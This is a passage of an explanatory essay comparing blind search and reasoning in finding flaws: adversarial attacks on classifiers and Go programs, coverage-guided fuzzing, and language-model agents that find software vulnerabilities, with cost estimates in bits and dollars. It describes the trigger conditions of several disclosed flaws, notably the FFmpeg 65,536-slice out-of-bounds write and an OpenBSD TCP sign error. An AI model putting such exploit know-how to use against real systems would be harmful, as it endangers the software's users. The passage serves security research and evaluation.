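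Understanding an attack helps most when the attacker cannot practice against the victim. Without further training, the ring attacker won only 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other very strong programs. One of Wang's colleagues, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and learned its strategy. He then won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. He also beat Leela Zero when it examined 100,000 positions per move. Wang and colleagues conclude that the search found a strategy people can learn, not just a particular sequence of moves. Other players have since used it to beat several more top Go programs.

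### Where gradients give no help

Gradient descent needs a slope to follow, and many systems don't have one. A check that returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail is flat everywhere except at the threshold, where it jumps. Go moves are also discrete. Carlini says that attackers facing such problems have to invent a smooth substitute for the goal or use a search that doesn't need gradients. Raising a substitute score may not produce the failure that the attacker wants.

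Even a smooth loss can have flat places, where the gradient is zero. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) points out that an attack that only follows the gradient can stop at any of these, whether it is a peak or a saddle point. A saddle point is like a mountain pass, level at the top but with higher ground on two sides. The paper proposes moving the search in the direction in which the surface curves upwards most. Starting from many random points, as Mądry and colleagues did, can also keep the search from getting stuck. On a completely flat plateau the curvature is zero as well, so the search can escape only by luck or with outside knowledge.

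Gradient descent fails almost entirely to learn some simple rules. One example is a *parity function* on strings of 100 bits, defined by a secret set of about half the positions. The answer is 1 if those positions hold an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Any two different sets give the same answer on exactly half of all strings, so a guess that is wrong about one position does no better than one that is wrong about forty. When a network trains to predict the answer, the slopes averaged over all strings are almost the same whichever set is secret. They typically differ by about one part in 10¹⁵, whereas estimating them from a billion random strings leaves an error of about three parts in 100,000.

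Someone who suspects a parity rule can find the set with ordinary algebra. Each string and its answer form one linear equation, and slightly more than 100 of them are usually enough to solve for the set. Parity functions are hard to learn, but an attacker who knows the set can change the answer by flipping any one of its bits.

### Whether classifiers have become harder to fool

Image classifiers have become better at resisting attack, but slowly. The usual test uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and lets the attacker change each pixel value by at most 8. In 2017, the best network that Mądry and colleagues trained got 45.8 per cent of the pictures right under a 20-step PGD attack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined 186 networks trained to resist attack. On the same task, the best of them gets 75.28 per cent right against AutoAttack, a stronger set of four attacks,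 and 93.6 per cent right when there is no attack. On ImageNet, with half the limit, the 30 networks in the comparison average 46.7 per cent under attack.

This resistance comes with lower accuracy on ordinary pictures. Bunzel compared the networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and found that the resistant networks were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

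More computing power alone is unlikely to make networks as robust as people. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) raised the record for adversarial robustness on CIFAR-10 from 71 to 74 per cent in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, and fitted curves to predict how much larger networks and more data would help. The curves level off near 90 per cent. Matching people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end processors.

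In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed attacked pictures to people and estimated that people too would reach only about 90 per cent on this test. In about a tenth of cases, the attack had changed the picture so much that its original label no longer fitted. Those pictures are faults in the test, so part of the remaining gap between the classifiers' scores and 100 per cent does not count against the classifiers.

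*Ironing Out the Squiggles* cites further evidence that training against attacks does more than hide the problem. When PGD attacks a digit classifier trained this way, it has to make visible changes, such as removing part of the loop of a 9 to make a 4. In another experiment, attacks on resistant photo classifiers also changed what people saw, while random changes of the same size did not. Following the gradient had therefore produced small changes that move an image from one category towards another for people as well as for classifiers.

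But a classifier can resist small changes to a photo without categorizing images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched for new pictures on which two resistant ImageNet classifiers would confidently disagree, for example with one labeling a picture "lion" and the other "race car". Their evolutionary search, which needs no gradients, adjusted the 130 numbers that control an image generator, testing 22 pictures per generation for up to 500 generations. A run needed at most about 11,000 pictures, far fewer than the 150,529 tries needed to estimate a single gradient over all the pixel values. The search had far fewer directions to cover because the generator already produced picture-like images.

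Sixty people then chose between the two labels for 1,008 of these pictures. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6 and 51.3 per cent of the time, while the majority view of other people matched them at least 85 per cent of the time. The classifiers' average had to be 50 per cent, because the two compared on each picture always disagreed and each person could side with only one. It is informative, though, that none of the four did noticeably better than the others. A fairer test used 17 other resistant classifiers that had played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3 per cent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time.

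## Random testing of software and what it misses

Programmers often use blind search to find security flaws. In *fuzzing*, a tool called a fuzzer feeds a program millions of random or damaged inputs and records which ones make it crash. *Coverage-guided fuzzing* adds selection. The fuzzer keeps any input that makes a new part of the program's code run, then alters copies of those inputs to create the next ones. Fuzzing is a purer case of blind search than AlphaEvolve, whose language model proposed sensible changes. It is also easier to assess than the stories about digital evolution, because researchers can run a fuzzer on programs with known flaws and count how many it misses.

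### The fuzzing loop

One of the best-known coverage-guided fuzzers is AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), which programmers now maintain as AFL++. AFL++'s *Afl Fuzz Approach* describes a loop that works roughly as follows:

1. A person supplies a few *seed inputs*, such as small valid image files, and the fuzzer puts them in a queue.
2. The fuzzer takes an input from the queue and makes altered copies. It flips bits, adds or subtracts small numbers, inserts values that often cause trouble, such as 0 or the largest possible integer, and deletes, repeats or joins blocks of data.
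3. It runs the program on each copy, ideally more than 500 times a second.
4. During each run, extra instructions in the program record every jump from one block of code to another, and roughly how often each jump happened.
5. If a copy caused a new jump, or a clearly different number of jumps, the fuzzer adds it to the queue. Otherwise it discards the copy.
6. If the program crashed or hung, the fuzzer saves the input for a person to examine.

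Recording the jumps between blocks of code gives more feedback than recording only the blocks. A run through blocks A, B, C, D and E executes the same blocks as a run through A, B, D, C and E, but the second run contains the new jumps B to D, D to C and C to E.

AFL++'s *Technical Details*, an older description of the design, calls the alterations "nominally blind", because the fuzzer doesn't reason about how a change to a file will affect the program. Selection makes a large difference all the same. In one test, AFL's developer fuzzed GNU patch, a program that applies lists of edits to text files. The seed was a dummy text file that caused 163 different jumps, and the fuzzer had to discover the format of an edit list for itself:

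| What the fuzzer kept | Different jumps reached | Most complete file it produced |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 265 | First four bytes of an edit list |
| Inputs that ran new blocks | 1,130 | Almost valid edit list |
| Inputs that caused new jumps | 2,070 | Edit list with one section |
| Inputs that caused new jumps or new counts | 2,597 | Edit list with four sections |

The fuzzer adds useful inputs to the queue and keeps the old ones. Some earlier fuzzers evolved a single file to cover as much code as possible, but in AFL's tests this did little better than fuzzing with no selection. One file often can't use every feature of a format, whereas a queue can hold a separate file for each.

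A fuzzer's loop rewards novelty rather than failure, so the fuzzer explores the program and records any crashes it happens to cause. Projected gradient descent, by contrast, raises a classifier's error at each step. In fuzzing, only the people who set up the crash detector want to make the program fail.

Even so, fuzzing finds many flaws. Google's OSS-Fuzz service continuously runs several fuzzers, including AFL++, on open-source software. Google's *OSS-Fuzz* (2017) reported that, five months after its launch, the service was processing 10 trillion inputs a day and had found over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects. By May 2025, the date of the latest totals on Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page, it had helped people find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs across 1,000 projects.

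### Guessing a four-byte value

Many programs check part of their input against an exact value, which programmers call a magic value. For example, a file format may require certain opening bytes. *Program State Abstraction for Feedback-Driven Fuzz Testing using Likely Invariants* (2020) gives the example of a function that fails only if a four-byte number equals the base-16 number 0xbabdcafe.

Four bytes can hold 2³² values, or about 4.3 billion, so guessing the whole number at random takes about that many tries on average. At 1,000 tries a second, that is some 50 days. Selection can't speed this up, because the program takes the same branch after every wrong guess, even if three of the four bytes are right.

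Now suppose the program checks the four bytes one at a time, with a separate jump after each. A guess with the right first byte causes a new jump, so the fuzzer keeps it and moves on to the second. Each byte takes 256 random guesses on average, so all four take 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries, or about a second. The fuzzer also has to change the right part of the file. If it picks one of 1,000 positions at random for each try, it needs about a million tries, or 17 minutes. With an eight-byte value, guessing all the bytes at once would take about 585 million years, while guessing byte by byte in the right place would take two seconds.

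The flaw is equally rare in both versions of the program, and only the feedback differs. In Coral's one-kilobyte system, too, the search became easy once the score counted matching bits. With a fuzzer, programmers can add this feedback themselves. A programmer nicknamed laf-intel published a tool for this in *Circumventing Fuzzing Roadblocks with Compiler Transformations* (2016). The tool splits comparisons into smaller ones during compilation, so that AFL can work out the secret value step by step. AFL++ has the same feature, called *laf-intel instrumentation*, which is off by default.

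### Other ways past exact values and checksums

Splitting comparisons usually requires the program's source code. A fuzzer called RedQueen avoids this by monitoring comparisons while the program runs. *Fuzzing Symbolic Expressions* (2021) explains that RedQueen puts random bytes into the input and checks whether any of them appear in a comparison. If the program compares bytes 9 to 12 of a file with 0xbabdcafe, RedQueen can read both values and replace those bytes with 0xbabdcafe. This also works if the program first makes a simple change to the bytes, such as reversing their order, but not if it scrambles them thoroughly.

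Another fuzzer, Angora, finds which input bytes affect a comparison and then adjusts them by gradient descent, which attackers also use on image classifiers. Finding those bytes requires *taint analysis*, which follows the input through the whole program. *Improving AFL++ CmpLog* (2022) describes taint analysis as more accurate than RedQueen's approach but requiring a lot of computation.

*Symbolic execution* treats the input as a set of unknowns. It follows the program's instructions, collects conditions such as x = 0xbabdcafe or 3x + 7 > 100, and passes them to a program that solves them. The solver finds a magic value immediately, just as algebra can find a parity function that gradient descent fails to learn. Symbolic execution derives the input from the code instead of trying variants, so it is no longer blind search.

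Each branch can double the number of routes through a program, so 30 independent branches give more than a billion. *Full-speed Fuzzing* (2018) names this growth as the main limit on symbolic execution in complex programs. The tool Driller therefore relies mostly on ordinary fuzzing and uses symbolic execution only when the fuzzer stops making progress.

Checksums are harder to get past than magic values. A checksum is a number calculated from the rest of a file and stored with it, so that programs can detect damage. When a fuzzer changes the data, the stored checksum no longer matches, and the program rejects the file before running the code the change might have tested. *WEIZZ* (2019) reports that measuring partial matches, which works well for magic values, doesn't help with checksums. A fuzzer might find the right checksum for one file byte by byte, but its next change to the data would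 make that checksum wrong.

The usual way to get past a checksum check is to remove it from the copy of the program under test. If a file then crashes that copy, a tool inserts the correct checksum so that the file also crashes the original program. TaintScope automates this with taint analysis to find the check and symbolic execution to repair the file. RedQueen's method of copying values can also fill in many checksums.

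### Counters and unusual states

Some flaws appear only after a program has repeated something many times. The fuzzer AFL sorts the number of times a jump happens into eight ranges: 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. It treats an input as new if it raises a count from 3 to 4, but not if it raises the count from 200 to 60,000. If a program fails only after 60,000 repetitions, AFL can't detect most of the progress toward that failure.

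Comparison splitting can help here only if the program compares the counter with a fixed limit, and often the flaw is that this comparison is missing. Symbolic execution could in principle work out the number of repetitions, but it would have to follow the program through all of them, and the number of possible paths can grow with each repetition.

A program can also fail because of an unusual combination of values. Suppose it crashes only when a picture is both compressed and zero pixels wide. If the queue already holds one file that is compressed and another that is zero pixels wide, the fuzzer has already recorded every jump involved. A copy that combines the two features then doesn't count as new, so it helps only if it crashes the program at once. *Program State Abstraction for Feedback-Driven Fuzz Testing using Likely Invariants*, the 2020 paper with the 0xbabdcafe example, proposes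 giving the fuzzer feedback about a program's values as well as its jumps. Its "likely invariants" are rules that the values have obeyed so far, such as "the width is always above zero", and an input that breaks one counts as new. This works better for unusual combinations than for long counters, because breaking the rule "there are never more than eight slices" with a ninth slice doesn't guide the fuzzer toward 60,000.

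### Code that no test reaches and flaws that cause no crash

Fuzzers usually test a library, a collection of functions for other programs to use, through a *harness*. The harness is a small program that passes the fuzzer's input to one or more of the library's functions. If no harness calls a function, the fuzzer will never run it, no matter how many machines it runs on.

According to The Hacker News (2024), Google found a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that had probably been there for two decades. Google said that no existing harness written by a person could have exposed it. The company had begun using language models to write harnesses, which brought more than 370,000 extra lines of code under test across 272 projects. Existing harnesses can also be faulty. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* (2026) reported that repairing such harnesses had exposed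 two old library bugs, one of which had been in OpenSSL for 25 years.

AFL++ recognises only crashes and hangs as failures. A program that reads a few bytes beyond the end of its data may keep running normally, so testers add *sanitizers*, tools that stop the program as soon as they detect an error. AddressSanitizer, for example, detects memory errors like this one. OSS-Fuzz runs its fuzzers with sanitizers, which reveals many flaws that would not otherwise cause a crash or hang.

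A sanitizer can't detect every security breach, because it only checks for particular kinds of error. The British cash machines that accepted a thief's PIN for a stranger's account, for example, were working as programmed. To find such a flaw by fuzzing, someone would first have to write a test for it, such as "report an error if one person's PIN opens another person's account". Testers who have thought of that rule may not need the fuzzer to find the flaw.

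### Why each new flaw costs more than the last

More computing power does not make up for these blind spots. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) studied how the number of flaws found grows with the number of machines. They ran two fuzzers, AFL and Google's LibFuzzer, on almost 300 open-source programs, using the equivalent of more than four years on one processor core. Most runs lasted six hours, though one program ran for 90 days.

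They found that each additional flaw required multiplying the number of machines, rather than adding a fixed number. Suppose that going from 25,000 machines to 2.5 million reveals five new bugs in a month. By this rule, once those five were fixed, an attacker using the same fuzzer would need 250 million machines to find another five in a month. Each doubling would reveal only about 0.75 new bugs on average.

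Code coverage grew in much the same way, and sometimes even more slowly. On the network analyser Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did.

Adding machines helps much more with finding known flaws again than with finding new ones. Böhme and Falk estimated that 512 machines could reproduce in under a minute the crashes that one machine had taken almost six hours to find in 166 programs. They calculated this by dividing the times from single-machine runs by 512, assuming that 512 machines produce inputs 512 times as fast and share their discoveries instantly. The speedup for known flaws follows directly from that assumption, but the growing amount of computing needed to find new flaws is a real finding, because it depends on how discoveries slowed down as the runs went on. In practice, more machines would be needed than Böhme and Falk estimated, since their own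 small trial showed that fuzzers that don't share their queues gain much less from extra machines.

Random testing can be treated like sampling species in ecology. A naturalist who sets traps in a forest catches most of the common species within days but may wait years for the rarest. In testing, if a random input triggers flaw i with probability pᵢ, the chance of finding that flaw within n tries is 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The sum of these chances over all the flaws is the expected number found.

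Suppose a program has ten flaws. One input in 1,000 triggers the most common, one in 10,000 the next, and so on down to one in a trillion. If a tester tries 1,000 random inputs a second, the average wait is a second for the first flaw, 12 days for the seventh, 116 days for the eighth and 32 years for the tenth. If the tester continues after two weeks with ten times as many machines, another two weeks will probably reveal only about one more flaw, although the machines will find the seventh again in a little over a day on average.

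The amount of testing needed rises because some flaws are much rarer than others. If one input in a million triggered each of the ten flaws, three hours of testing would almost certainly find them all.

This model assumes that the odds of triggering each flaw stay the same, as they do in blind fuzzing without selection. Coverage feedback changes the odds as the queue grows, and Böhme and Falk use the model only to partly explain their results. The law also applies only while the fuzzer stays the same. A fuzzing researcher told Böhme and Falk that better feedback can reduce the effort of finding a bug by orders of magnitude. For example, splitting the comparison with 0xbabdcafe turns one of the hardest flaws to trigger into one of the easiest.

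Part of the study comes close to the fair count that the stories about evolution lack. Google's fuzzer test suite contains 25 programs, each with at least one known vulnerability. Böhme and Falk plotted the results for 12 of these vulnerabilities, using 20 runs of up to six hours on each program. LibFuzzer found the one in c-ares within 20 seconds in every run, but it never found two others, in HarfBuzz and lcms. Fuzzers probably miss a larger share of flaws than these results show, because a test suite can include only flaws that somebody has found.

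### The flaw in FFmpeg

Fuzzers can run faulty code for years without exposing the fault. One example is a flaw that became known in April 2026 in FFmpeg, software that browsers, phones and streaming services use to process video. Fuzzing by OSS-Fuzz had already found 17 other vulnerabilities in FFmpeg by May 2017. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos Preview found the flaw.

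The flaw concerned H.264, one of the most common video formats. It divides each video frame into one or more slices, and each slice into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. To smooth the edges between blocks, FFmpeg sometimes has to look at a neighbouring block, but only if both blocks belong to the same slice. FFmpeg therefore keeps a table of which slice each block belongs to.

Each entry in this table has 16 bits, so it can hold a number from 0 to 65,535. Before decoding, FFmpeg fills the table with 65,535 as a marker meaning "no slice here". The counter that numbers the slices has 32 bits, and FFmpeg sets no upper limit on it. Real videos use only a few slices per frame, so the counter normally stays far below the marker.

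An attacker can build a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from 0 to 65,535. At one block per slice, the picture is 4,096 by 4,096 pixels. When FFmpeg reaches a block at the edge of the picture in the last slice, it checks whether the position beyond the edge belongs to slice 65,535. The table entry there is the marker, which is also 65,535, so FFmpeg treats that position as a neighbouring block. It then writes outside the memory it has reserved and crashes.

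The marker dates from 2003, and a rewrite of the code in 2010 turned the mistake into a vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues do not consider it critical, because it lets an attacker write only a few bytes in the wrong place and they think it would be hard to do more with it than crash the program.

Running the faulty line doesn't reveal the flaw, because the line gives the right answer for every slice number except 65,535. For a block in slice 3, FFmpeg compares 3 with 65,535 and correctly finds no neighbour. A coverage record shows that the comparison ran and which way the program went, but not which numbers it compared. Even the wrong answer doesn't look new in that record, because it causes the same jump as a real neighbour in the same slice. Google said of the OpenSSL flaw that covering a line does not guarantee that a function is free of bugs.

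The usual feedback also doesn't lead a fuzzer towards 65,536 slices. AFL treats all counts of 128 or more alike. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SC8JK49A · ffmpeg/ffmpeg*, which concerns a different flaw, includes a log from an FFmpeg fuzzing harness that used 8-bit counters. An 8-bit counter holds only 256 values, so if it wraps round to zero, it reads the same after 65,536 jumps as after none. AFL also prioritises small files that run quickly and, by default, stops any run that takes more than about five times as long as usual. These rules save time on most programs, but they work against files with tens of thousands of slices.

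A widely repeated figure about this flaw comes from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which says that automated testing tools had hit the faulty line "five million times without ever catching the problem". PiunikaWeb (2026) attributes the number to Anthropic. Carlini and colleagues don't repeat it in their technical account of the flaw, and Anthropic doesn't say which tools it counted or over what period.

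Running the line five million times is also less impressive than it sounds. A high-definition frame contains 8,160 blocks, so at one run per block, FFmpeg would reach that count in about 20 seconds of ordinary video. If the slice numbers in the tests had been spread evenly from 0 to 65,535, about 76 of the five million would have equalled the marker. The tests missed the flaw because they used almost the same few slice numbers every time, so running many more of them would have made little difference.

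In this kind of test, Claude Mythos Preview reads the source code, guesses where a flaw might be, and runs the program to check. It used the same crash detector as many fuzzers, AddressSanitizer, so its advantage over them lay in choosing what to try. But understanding code doesn't guarantee success. Carlini and colleagues say that everyone who had reviewed this code since 2010 had also missed the flaw.

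Carlini and colleagues chose the FFmpeg flaw as one of three particularly interesting finds, so we can't tell from it how serious the flaws that fuzzers miss usually are. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the full result of one scan. In November 2026, Anthropic's AI scanning service reported 45 claimed vulnerabilities in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, and rated one medium in severity and the other 44 low.

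## How many tries blind search needs, and how many reasoning saves

Fuzzers ran FFmpeg's faulty line millions of times without exposing the flaw, while a language model that read the code exposed it in a search of several hundred runs. Each of the model's runs cost as much as a billion or more fuzzer runs, so counting tries alone overstates the advantage of reasoning. A fair comparison also needs the price of each try and its chance of success.

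### Selection measured in bits

If every try has the same chance p of hitting a flaw, finding it takes 1/p tries on average. The chance of having found it is about 63 per cent after 1/p tries and 95 per cent after 3/p. A search of N tries will therefore probably find a flaw that one input in N triggers and miss one that is much rarer.

Bits are a convenient unit for this. One bit halves the possibilities, so singling out one input in N takes log₂ N bits, and each doubling of the number of tries adds one bit. (Keeping the best of n answers moves a language model by at most ln n nats of KL divergence, which is the same amount as log₂ n bits.)

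| Search | Tries | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 runs of a reasoning system | 10³ | 10 |
| One processor core for a day, at 1,000 tries a second | 9 × 10⁷ | 26 |
| The same core for a year | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 35 |
| All of OSS-Fuzz for a day, at its 2017 rate | 10¹³ | 43 |
| A billion tries a second since the Big Bang | 4 × 10²⁶ | 88 |

Blind search needs about 2^32 tries to find a secret four-byte value such as 0xbabdcafe, and one core can make that many within a year. An eight-byte value needs about 2^64 tries, which would take the whole of OSS-Fuzz about 5,000 years. The version of Coral's one-kilobyte system in which 7,668 bits had to match needs about 2^7,668. Adding machines can't make a search that large feasible, because each additional bit doubles the number of tries.

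Feedback splits a long search into short ones. When a program checks the four bytes one after another, the fuzzer can find them in four 8-bit searches instead of one 32-bit search, so the tries add up instead of multiplying.

When prior knowledge raises the chance of success from p to q at the start, it divides the number of tries by q/p and saves log₂(q/p) bits. A hint that doubles the chance saves one bit, and a tester who copies the four-byte value out of the source code saves all 32.

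### No free lunch

Feedback and knowledge help only if the problem has some regularity they can use. In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved a *no-free-lunch theorem* about this. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) states that all search methods that meet certain conditions perform exactly the same on average over all possible problems. Let f be a function that scores every input, let a be a search method that never repeats an input, and let d be the list of scores from its first m tries. The sum of P(d | f, m, a) over all possible f is the same for every a.

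To see why, suppose a program accepts only three inputs and either passes or crashes on each, so there are eight possible programs. Whichever input a tester tries first, four of the eight crash on it. If the program passes, four possibilities remain, and two of them crash on whichever input the tester tries next. Earlier results give the tester no information about the untried inputs, so no order of testing is better than another.

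No-free-lunch theorems average over every possible table of results, and almost all of those tables have no pattern. A table for one-kilobyte inputs has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ entries, while a one-megabyte program has only about eight million bits to describe them, so real programs account for a vanishingly small share of the tables. The theorems therefore don't rule out a general-purpose method, although *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) notes that people often cite them to argue that they do. The paper, which deals with classification, proves that some methods do better than others once simpler problems get more weight, but no computer can run its ideal methods exactly.

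A simple flaw can still be hard to find by trial. The function that fails on 0xbabdcafe is a few lines long, but a search that uses only pass-or-fail results has to go through billions of values, because those results don't reveal the pattern in the code. The theorem covers only methods that learn by trying inputs, so it doesn't rule out reading the code.

### What a try costs

Amazon rents out processor cores for about 5 cents an hour. A fuzzer that makes 1,000 tries a second therefore gets about 70 million tries per dollar. Guessing a four-byte value this way costs about $61, and an eight-byte value about $260 billion.

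Carlini and colleagues report how much it cost to find flaws by reasoning. They ran Claude Mythos Preview about 1,000 times on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for under $20,000 in total. The runs produced several dozen findings, the most serious of which was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that responds over TCP, the protocol behind most internet traffic. The run that found it cost under $50, but they warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could have predicted which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000 and found several important flaws besides the one with 65,536 slices.

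At $20 a run, one attempt by the language model costs as much as 1.4 billion tries by a fuzzer, or about 30 bits of blind search. If one run in 1,000 finds a particular flaw, finding it with the model costs $20,000 on average, and a fuzzer is cheaper if more than one in 1.4 trillion of its inputs triggers the flaw. This comparison assumes that somebody has already built a harness that passes the fuzzer's inputs to the faulty code, and that a crash would reveal the flaw.

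The OpenBSD flaw shows how much depends on that assumption. A computer receiving data over TCP can report which ranges of bytes have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps between them. OpenBSD crashed if a report covered the only gap in the list and the report's starting position passed two checks, one that it was at or before the start of the gap and one that it was after the last byte reported so far. No ordinary position passes both, but OpenBSD compared 32-bit positions by subtracting them, and the result has the wrong sign when they are about 2³¹ apart, so a position that far away can pass both.

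By that arithmetic, the number of starting positions that pass both tests is at most the distance between the gap's start and the last byte reported. If that distance is 1,000 bytes, at most 1,000 of 4.3 billion positions pass, and guessing one takes at least four million tries on average. A fuzzer could make four million tries for about 6 cents, and a hundred times as many would cost only $6. But the fuzzer would also need a harness that opens a connection, puts exactly one gap on the list and sends every try to the right field. Somebody who understood the code well enough to build that harness would already have done most of the work of finding the flaw.

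### Fuzzers and code readers on the same flaws

The closest thing to a contest with equal budgets comes from Team Atlanta, which won the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Its system Gondar lists the places where a Java program does something risky, such as running a command or opening a file. Language-model agents then read the code leading there and write inputs to reach and exploit it, while the fuzzer Jazzer runs alongside. *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) compares the two on 54 known flaws in 22 projects, pricing the fuzzing at Amazon's rates:

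| System | Total cost | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Jazzer, 3 cores for 12 hours per target | $98 | 8 |
| Jazzer, 50 cores for 24 hours per target | $3,264 | 8 |
| Jazzer, steered towards the known location of each flaw | $98 | 12 |
| Gondar with GPT-5-nano, a small model | $182 | 27 |
| Gondar with GLM-5, an open-weight model | $392 | 35 |
| Gondar with Gemini 2.5 Pro | $3,051 | 41 |

The larger Jazzer run used 33 times as much computing as the smaller one, which is only about five more bits, and exploited no new flaws. With GPT-5-nano, Gondar spent $84 more than the smaller Jazzer run and exploited 19 more flaws, at under $5 each. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* reports that half of the targets reached 95 per cent of their final code coverage within 15 minutes. Many of the flaws Jazzer missed needed an input with a strict format, such as a valid archive or a well-formed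 XML document, which random changes usually break.

Team Atlanta built both Gondar and the benchmark, and the benchmark's flaws belong to 12 types that Gondar supports. Fuzzing does much better on other flaws. *SoK* (2026), a review of the AI Cyber Challenge, describes an experiment that ran ordinary fuzzers three times on the final's 63 planted flaws, for up to six hours each time, with 16 cores per target. They found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. The experiment took 8,906 core-hours, which would cost about $460 at Amazon's price, or $13 per flaw found, compared with $66 to $74 for Gondar with the most expensive models.

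Six of the seven finalists each found between 7 and 16 flaws that these fuzzers had missed. Together, the finalists found 22 such flaws, and for 15 of them the organizers had supplied the recent code change that contained the flaw. The finalists also missed some flaws that plain fuzzing found, mostly for mundane reasons such as full disks and failed builds. A few flaws were missed by everyone, including one that required an input encrypted with AES and then encoded as text. Language models could follow each step but made mistakes along the way.

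The code reader had a similar lead in a larger test. OpenSSF's *CRSBench Results* compares each project's own fuzzer with an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6, on 304 flaws in C, C++ and Java programs. The agent found 244 flaws and the fuzzers found 80, including six that the agent missed.

The agent and the fuzzer each had 16 cores for up to eight hours per trial, but the agent also spent an average of $17.07 on the language model. Judging by the overall bill in OpenSSF's *CRSBench*, eight hours on 16 cores costs about $5, so the agent's total of about $22 would have paid for roughly four times as much fuzzing, or two more bits of search. Under Böhme and Falk's law, each new flaw requires multiplying the number of machines, so four times as much fuzzing would find far fewer than another 164 flaws.

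Tests on known flaws may overstate a language model's ability, because it may have seen some of those flaws in training. Carlini and colleagues switched to undiscovered flaws partly for this reason. Some of the bugs in CRSBench are real ones that were already public, so a few of the agent's successes may be recall from training.

### What a hint is worth

Knowledge can shorten a search a great deal or hardly at all, and some experiments let us estimate the saving in bits. Park and Yun (2026), in *Agentic Fuzzing*, gave a language-model agent old bugs from V8, the JavaScript engine in Google Chrome, and asked it to look for others with the same cause. They then ran the agent without the old bugs, on the same budget of about $1,000. At three settings for the model's reasoning effort, the agent found 3, 2 and 4 flaws with the old bugs and 1, 1 and 0 without them. Finding nine flaws instead of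 two for about the same money is a saving of about 2.2 bits. The sample is small, though, and if the old bugs made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 7 per cent of the time.

One of their finds resembles the FFmpeg flaw. An earlier bug in one of V8's compilers came from storing a large count in 16 bits, and a JavaScript function with about 65,534 local variables triggered it. The agent looked for the same mistake elsewhere and found it in another compiler, where a WebAssembly program triggered it with two branch tables of 33,000 entries each, because their total of 66,000 doesn't fit in 16 bits. The two triggers share almost no text, so a fuzzer making changes to the JavaScript file would have stayed far from the WebAssembly program.

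Even with a hint, a reasoning run depends partly on luck. Park and Yun took the hints that had led to 21 discoveries and ran each another five times. Their best design found the flaw again in 32 of 105 runs, less than a third. The 1/p rule applies to reasoning systems too, but with a much larger p than in blind search.

A weak hint can still save work if it takes little compute to produce. De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Here, Then Decide*, used a small model that scores a function in a fraction of a second, without writing any text. Given a vulnerable function and its repaired version, the model would score the vulnerable one higher only 56 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50. But on 75 known flaws, it put the faulty function among a project's top 25 candidates 1.4 times as often as a random order did. This improvement is worth about half a bit, and it saves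 reviewers nearly a third of their reading for the same number of finds. After checks by stronger agents and people, a search of more than 4,000 projects confirmed 187 flaws.

At the expensive end, De Wachter and colleagues cite an OpenAI run that validated 948 flaws in the Linux kernel for $1,213,430, or about $1,280 each. Each flaw could give an ordinary user more control of the machine than they should have, which makes it worth more to an attacker than a typical crash.

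### Better models or bigger budgets

Carlini and colleagues compared several language models by running each one once on roughly 7,000 entry points into about 1,000 open-source projects from the OSS-Fuzz collection. They graded the worst crash in each run on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, full control over what the program does next. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases, tier 2 in about 100, and tier 3 in one. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten at tier 5.

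Mythos Preview caused a minor crash at about 8.5 per cent of the entry points, two to four times the older models' rate, which is a gain of one or two bits. The difference is larger at the top of the scale, where one in 700 of its runs ended in full control, while the older models never reached full control in about 7,000 runs each. The test fixes the number of tries but not the spending, since a run may cost more with one model than with another.

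Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed all the public evidence, treating finding flaws and exploiting them separately. For exploitation, it combined about 15 benchmarks and put Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent range of 3 to 13 months. For finding flaws, it concluded that the practical gain was unclear. Reports of serious flaws from 21 large organizations were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262 per cent above it in May, just after Mythos Preview's release. But Anthropic had offered the companies taking part up to $100 million in free use of its models, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

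Several of those companies told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times faster. This doesn't contradict Epoch AI's conclusion, because the number of flaws found is roughly the number of tries times the chance of success, and a tenfold rise could come from either. To tell which, someone would have to run an old and a new model on the same code with the same budget. Epoch AI knew of no public benchmark that did this for finding flaws and on which models could still improve. The nearest was an internal Anthropic test, in which Mythos Preview caused a crash 76.7 per cent of the time and the cheaper-tier Claude Opus 4.8 did so 61.5 per cent.

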